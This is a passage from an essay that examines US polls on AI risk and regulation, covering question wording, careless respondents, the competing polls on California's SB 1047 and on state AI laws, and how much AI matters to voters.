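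1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/333 + 1/333)) ≈ 0.074

A gap must therefore exceed about 7.4 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap between the original wording and the version without arguments was 4 points, so the effect of including the fears expressed in the letter could plausibly be anything from a 3-point fall to an 11-point rise. Even if the true effect were 7 points, a test of this size would fail to detect it about half the time.

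Support for the original wording fell from 69% to 61% in about a week. By the same arithmetic, chance would usually account for a change of no more than about 5 points. So 8 of the 12 points between the first poll and the version without arguments appeared with the pro-pause message still in place. The collection's caution is fair, but the message can't explain the whole gap.

Something else must have changed between the two polls. YouGov ran the first shortly after the letter came out. The second covered adult citizens rather than all adults, and its question about the pause came only after a series of questions on human extinction. Later polls suggest that 69% was the outlier. AI Impacts lists YouGov polls from June and August that found 56% and 58% support for a six-month pause, close to April's 57%.

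Rethink Priorities found only 51% in favour and 25% against in April. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, rather than how many, and added that others disagreed. It suggested that this more neutral framing might explain the lower support. That is possible, but YouGov's version, which also gave both sides, still got 60% support. Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, and recruited people differently, which could easily account for the 9-point gap.

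Earlier questions in a poll can sway later answers, though they don't always. In its first April poll, YouGov asked about extinction after people had read about the letter's "profound risks", and 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race. In the second poll, YouGov moved the pause question later and asked about eight other dangers alongside AI, and again 46% were concerned.

Context seems to have mattered more in two YouGov polls from 2026. In *Industry Regulation* (2026), where each respondent rated 25 industries, 59% said AI should be "much more regulated" and 20% said somewhat more. About two weeks later, in *AI poll results* (2026), which covered only AI, 48% chose the strongest option and 27% somewhat more. The totals, 79% and 75%, are close, so rating AI alongside utilities and news media may have made people feel more strongly about regulating it without changing many minds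 about whether to.

In a more direct test of how arguments affect opinion, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed messages about AI's environmental effects to a sample of 2,142 Americans. Positive messages reduced support for regulating AI and increased support for subsidies to adopt it. So reading about a benefit that has little to do with safety can shift people's views on regulation.

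*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which respondents choose between two imaginary regulations. To separate the effect of each feature, the experiment randomly varies whether the aim is safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms write the rules, and whether the rules are national or international. This design could help explain why support for "regulation" varies so much, since people who hear only that word have to fill in those details themselves.

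Some pollsters add information on purpose. A 2025 questionnaire by the Program for Public Consultation gives respondents examples of existing AI's failures, such as wrong information and biased treatment. People may give more considered answers after a briefing, but most voters haven't had one, and Hou and colleagues found that a single session of reading articles on AI's dangers can change people's views.

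### Agreement, carelessness and opinions made on the spot

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, especially if they have never thought about it. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll that AI Impacts lists, 50% agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat and 31% disagreed. But in 2023, when Rethink Priorities gave people a list of likely causes of extinction, only 4% picked AI. Fear of AI had, if anything, grown between the two polls, so the 2017 figure can't be a real ranking of threats. People could agree with the statement without comparing AI to other threats, such as nuclear war.

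Rethink Priorities asked about the CAIS statement in two ways and found that 59% agreed with it and 58% supported it. The similar results are mildly reassuring, but both questions used the same statement, so people inclined to go along with it could do so both times. A better check would be to show half the sample a statement with the opposite meaning.

Some respondents also answer carelessly. In 2013 the blogger Scott Alexander coined the term "Lizardman's Constant" for the few per cent of respondents who will endorse almost anything, after a poll in which 4% of Americans said that lizard people control society. Public First's poll seems to include a deliberate test for this. It asked how familiar people were with AI, cryptocurrency, neural nets and "Panagosha", which is apparently an invented name. Although 79% had never heard of Panagosha, 7% said they had, and another 5% said they could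 explain what it was.

If 12% of a sample claims to know something that probably doesn't exist, small percentages elsewhere in the poll deserve little trust. The share of people who said AI is already smarter than humans was 6% in a YouGov poll in April 2023, 10% in a Rethink Priorities poll the same month and 22% in a Morning Consult poll in August. Carelessness could account for much of the first two figures, but the answer options probably mattered more for the third. YouGov and Rethink Priorities let people say that AI would become smarter later. The Morning Consult options listed by AI Impacts only compare AI with humans today, so people impressed by AI's progress had no obvious way to say "not yet".

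Rethink Priorities also excluded people who failed either of two attention checks, and its figure was still 10%. Some of the people in that 10% were probably paying attention and thinking of tasks such as arithmetic or chess.

Careless answers can also create false differences between groups. About a fifth of Public First's respondents aged 25 to 44 claimed to have heard of Panagosha, compared with 3% of those 55 and over. The younger group was also about twice as likely to put the risk of extinction from AI at 50% or higher. Roser cites an opt-in poll on another subject, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked the same question on its randomly recruited panel and found 3%.

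Polls disagree about which age group fears AI most. In YouGov's opt-in poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. Monmouth's random-sample poll reports the opposite pattern, with 46% of those under 35 and 61% of those 55 and over worried about a threat to human existence. But Monmouth's summary says that concern "decreases with age", so it may have attached the figures to the wrong groups. If the figures are right, careless answers from young members of YouGov's panel could partly explain the conflict.

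People who answer carefully can still produce pseudo-opinions, as YouGov's second April poll shows. Before the poll mentioned any particular danger, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it and 53% about a pandemic doing so, even though anyone worried about either has reason to worry about humanity ending. YouGov attributes the difference to people being more likely to express concern when a cause is named, so some of the concern about AI in such polls probably didn't exist until the pollster asked.

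## How poll results are used in arguments about AI policy

In February 2023, a day after Monmouth published its poll, Stein-Perlman drew a conclusion from it about where people concerned about AI should put their effort. The argument has four steps:

1. Americans already worry about the dangers of AI.
2. Most of them already want it regulated.
3. Public support is "far from sufficient" for a good government response, which also depends on what the people in charge believe and what options they have.
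4. So the main task is to help those people understand the problem and act well, and not to make the public care.

Later polls support the first two steps, but the conclusion depends on what "care" means. Someone can favour regulation whenever a pollster asks about it and still never consider it when voting. If politicians respond only to voters who raise the issue themselves, making people care is still a large part of the work.

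Readers raised other objections in the comments. One argued that polls show the most support a policy is likely to get, because nobody had yet campaigned against a specific AI policy and support tends to waver once debate starts. Another doubted that the public understands AI. Someone replied that the public needs simple explanations, and that its opinion is a poor basis for policy in the meantime. This last claim seems too strong, because people can reasonably want medicines tested without knowing any pharmacology, though they would struggle to judge the details of a drug law.

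The longest exchange was about whether regulation would help. A critic thought it could drive researchers away or force companies to adopt safety procedures that don't work. Stein-Perlman answered that the post hadn't called for regulation, that some possible rules would be good and others bad, and that it was worth trying to make them better. The critic replied that pushing for political action without a plan to steer it is dangerous. Stein-Perlman's answer is a fair defence of the post, but the objection still applies to anyone who cites the public's general wish for regulation as support for a particular bill.

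### From a statement to a law

The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk shows how wide that gap can be. Between 55% and 70% of Americans agreed with it in the three polls of mid-2023. Opposition was 26% in Rethink Priorities' poll and 18% in YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), where another 27% weren't sure. Some opponents may also have accepted the danger. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) found that 36% of those who disagreed said other priorities mattered more, often climate change.

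The statement proposes no law, so agreeing with it doesn't commit anyone to a policy. Rethink Priorities warned that agreement might not carry over to specific policies, and that people might also back specific measures without agreeing with the statement. There are signs of both. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 70% agreed with the statement but only 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced research. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, 70% wanted an FDA-style agency for AI, more than the 59% who agreed with the statement in June. Pollsters therefore have to ask about a specific law to find out whether people support it.

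The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* gives the group's aims as to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". YouGov did the interviewing, so the figures are about as trustworthy as other opt-in results, but the announcement reported them imprecisely. It said that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. According to AI Impacts, 12% chose faster development on that question, and the 8% comes from a different question, about going "slowly and deliberately". The announcement also gave two different figures, 83% and 86%, for the share of voters who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

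### Rival polls on SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to make plans for preventing catastrophes. The bill was the first real test of whether public support for regulating AI would survive a campaign against a specific policy. Supporters and opponents both used polls, and The American Prospect reported on who was behind the polls and what questions they included.

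The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which co-sponsored SB1047, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision, described in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). The AI Policy Institute also ran several polls. After criticism of these polls, it wrote another with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

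| Poll (2024) | What voters read about the bill | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Companies must test for catastrophic risks and add "reasonable safeguards" | 77% | Not reported |
| Rosenblatt, August | Startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars, and jobs could leave California | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute, late August | Companies must run safety tests and may be liable for catastrophic harm | 70% | Not reported |
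| AI Policy Institute and Ball, September | The bill's main requirements, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

Bold Decision's question was the most misleading. It told voters that "small startup companies" could be fined if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". The American Prospect pointed out that the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million on training a model, which was more than any known model was estimated to have cost. The Chamber answered that the wording came directly from the bill. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) also lists which developers the bill covered among the points opponents got wrong.

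Before giving their opinion of the bill, voters had read in the previous question that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. According to Rosenblatt's summary, voters "express great concern" about the bill's effects on innovation and jobs, but none of the five published questions asked whether they were concerned about this.

The supporters' questions were more accurate but also easy to agree with. David Binder Research told voters that unsafe systems might shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons, and mentioned no costs or objections. In September another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, commissioned a national YouGov poll. Its *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80% of registered voters wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. Most people outside California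 had probably never heard of it. Even in California, 34% of respondents to a July poll were unsure what Newsom should do, while 52% wanted him to sign the bill and 14% wanted a veto (AI Policy Institute, *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Topline*, 2024).

The poll written with Ball is the best evidence, because each side had a say in the wording. After the 62% result, voters read further arguments from both sides, and 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the poll named prominent people and groups on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. "Support" and "agree more with" aren't the same question, so the 14-point fall from 62% to 48% is only a rough measure. It suggests that the commenter was right in 2023 to expect support to shrink once a policy was contested, but the supporters stayed well ahead.

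Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September, although most of the polls showed majority support for it. We can't infer his reasons from the polls.

### State laws or a national standard

In November 2025, while Congress was considering a bill to stop states from passing their own AI laws, two polls on the bill from the same week seemed to have opposite results. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, commissioned one from Morning Consult. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, published the other.

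TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) asked 1,978 registered voters to choose between "a single national development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own". They chose the national policy by 71% to 29%. The poll then mentioned the 1,000 or so AI bills in state legislatures, competition with China and the burden on startups, and asked again. The result was 75% to 25%. The small change suggests that the arguments affected the result less than the options offered, which included neither "don't know" nor a mixture of national and state rules.

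In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters, 53% supported a minimum federal standard that states could add to, and 34% supported a single national standard with no state additions. On the bill itself, 52% thought states should be allowed to make their own AI laws and 35% thought they shouldn't. Before these questions, the poll asked whether people trusted technology companies to prioritize safety and whether those companies had too much influence, which may have made people warier of a bill that the industry wanted.

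The two polls' results disagree less than their sponsors do. Someone who wants a federal minimum that states can add to would probably still choose TechNet's national policy over 50 separate ones. In TechNet's own poll, 70% agreed that national standards would be crucial and "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". So the 71% result shows that people want national rules, but it is weak evidence that they want to stop states from adding more.

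TechNet also overstates one result in its summary. It reports that 68% think state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the question was about "national security standards", which few people would expect a state to set.

After President Trump issued an order against state AI laws, critics used polls to argue that it went against public opinion. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. That is good evidence against leaving AI unregulated, but the industry could respond by citing its own figure of 71% support for a single policy. Demand Progress's question about adding to a federal minimum addresses the dispute more directly than either figure.

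### A campaign's own list

PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, also keeps a page of polls. It covers several countries and includes some results that are awkward for the campaign, such as a finding that only 49% of Americans supported an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI, with 20% opposed. The page also gives the shares of respondents who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement or were neutral, but it omits the same poll's finding that 68% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life.

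PauseAI credits the July 2023 poll on slowing AI to YouGov without naming the AI Policy Institute as its sponsor. It also repeats the mismatched figures of 72% and 8% from the institute's announcement. Readers can catch the mismatch in AI Impacts' collection, which names the sponsor and lists each question separately.

Another entry reports a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, in which 64% wanted developers either never to build superhuman AI or to wait for proof that it is safe and controllable. A campaign for a permanent ban can't count all of them as supporters, because some would accept superhuman AI if developers could show it was safe.

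### What drives votes

Few people consider AI the country's main problem. In September 2023, AI Impacts put the share at under 1%, citing an open-ended Gallup question. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the share naming advances in computers or technology, a broader category than AI, was under 0.5% from May to July 2026 and 1% in August and September.

Polls that offer a list of issues make AI look somewhat more important. In November 2023, Axios' *Poll* found that 27% called regulating AI a top priority, ranking it 11th of 15 issues. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in a 2026 survey, but it had risen more than any other issue over the past year and ranked above climate change, guns and abortion.

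AI had little direct effect on how people voted in the November 2026 midterms. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that AI came last among the issues in a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, in which 1% said it drove their vote. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

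In local votes on data centres, opponents of development won 40 of 41 contests, passing 27 measures against data centres and defeating 13 in favour of them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. These places weren't typical of the country, since somebody had to put the question on the ballot. Many voters were also concerned about electricity bills and water. But the results show that people will act on an issue they rank last when they can vote on it separately.

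Most people probably don't think about AI when they vote, which is a problem for anyone using national polls to threaten politicians. In the Demand Progress poll, 46% said they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who supported blocking state AI laws, and 30% said more likely, but the question itself prompted them to connect AI with their vote. The AI Policy Institute acknowledged the problem in its 2023 launch announcement, which said that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

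### Which warnings move people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view to Stein-Perlman in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, lobbyists and officials decide what happens, so campaigners need to make the public care more about it. To find out how, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction.

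Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so they saw each message about three times on average. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and extinction came last. Extinction did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth.

This method ranks messages well because people can't call all of them important, but it can't show whether any message works. One theme has to come last even if all six move people. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone went on to sign a petition or contact a representative. Their focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning theme, because people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

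People also give different answers when they have to name the risks themselves. In a Pew survey discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. Of these, 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and relationships, 17% mentioned losing control of AI, and only 9% mentioned job losses. This is a reason not to assume that people fear job losses most, though talking about jobs may still be a good way to get their attention.

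Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The data centre votes show that such pressure can stop a data centre from being built, but blocking one does not make AI models safer, and the developer may build elsewhere.

### The case for polling

Polls can still be useful to policymakers, and even those from opposing camps can reveal agreement. Demand Progress found that 86% wanted developers to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models, including 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans. Only 7% would let developers decide for themselves. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports on surveys of more than 40,000 Americans about 14 policy topics, including AI. Majorities of both parties agreed on 106 policies. Nearly all the questions concerned actual bills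 or government proposals, which makes the results more useful to legislators than answers to a general question about "regulation".

Polls also show officials where the public and specialists disagree. In Pew's surveys, 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours that debate about AI happens mostly among insiders, and that polling adds the views of people who don't spend their days thinking about it. The experts may be right about the economy, though Yam noted that they work in the field. Either way, politicians who justify a policy by its expected economic gains should know that most voters don't expect those gains.

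Dreksler and colleagues argue that policies which ignore public attitudes risk losing legitimacy and effectiveness. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of technology, accepts that officials should represent voters but adds that voters also elect them to lead and to judge long-term interests. These positions are compatible. A governor could reasonably conclude from the SB 1047 polls that Californians wanted developers to test their models, and still have to decide without guidance from the public whether $100 million was the right threshold.
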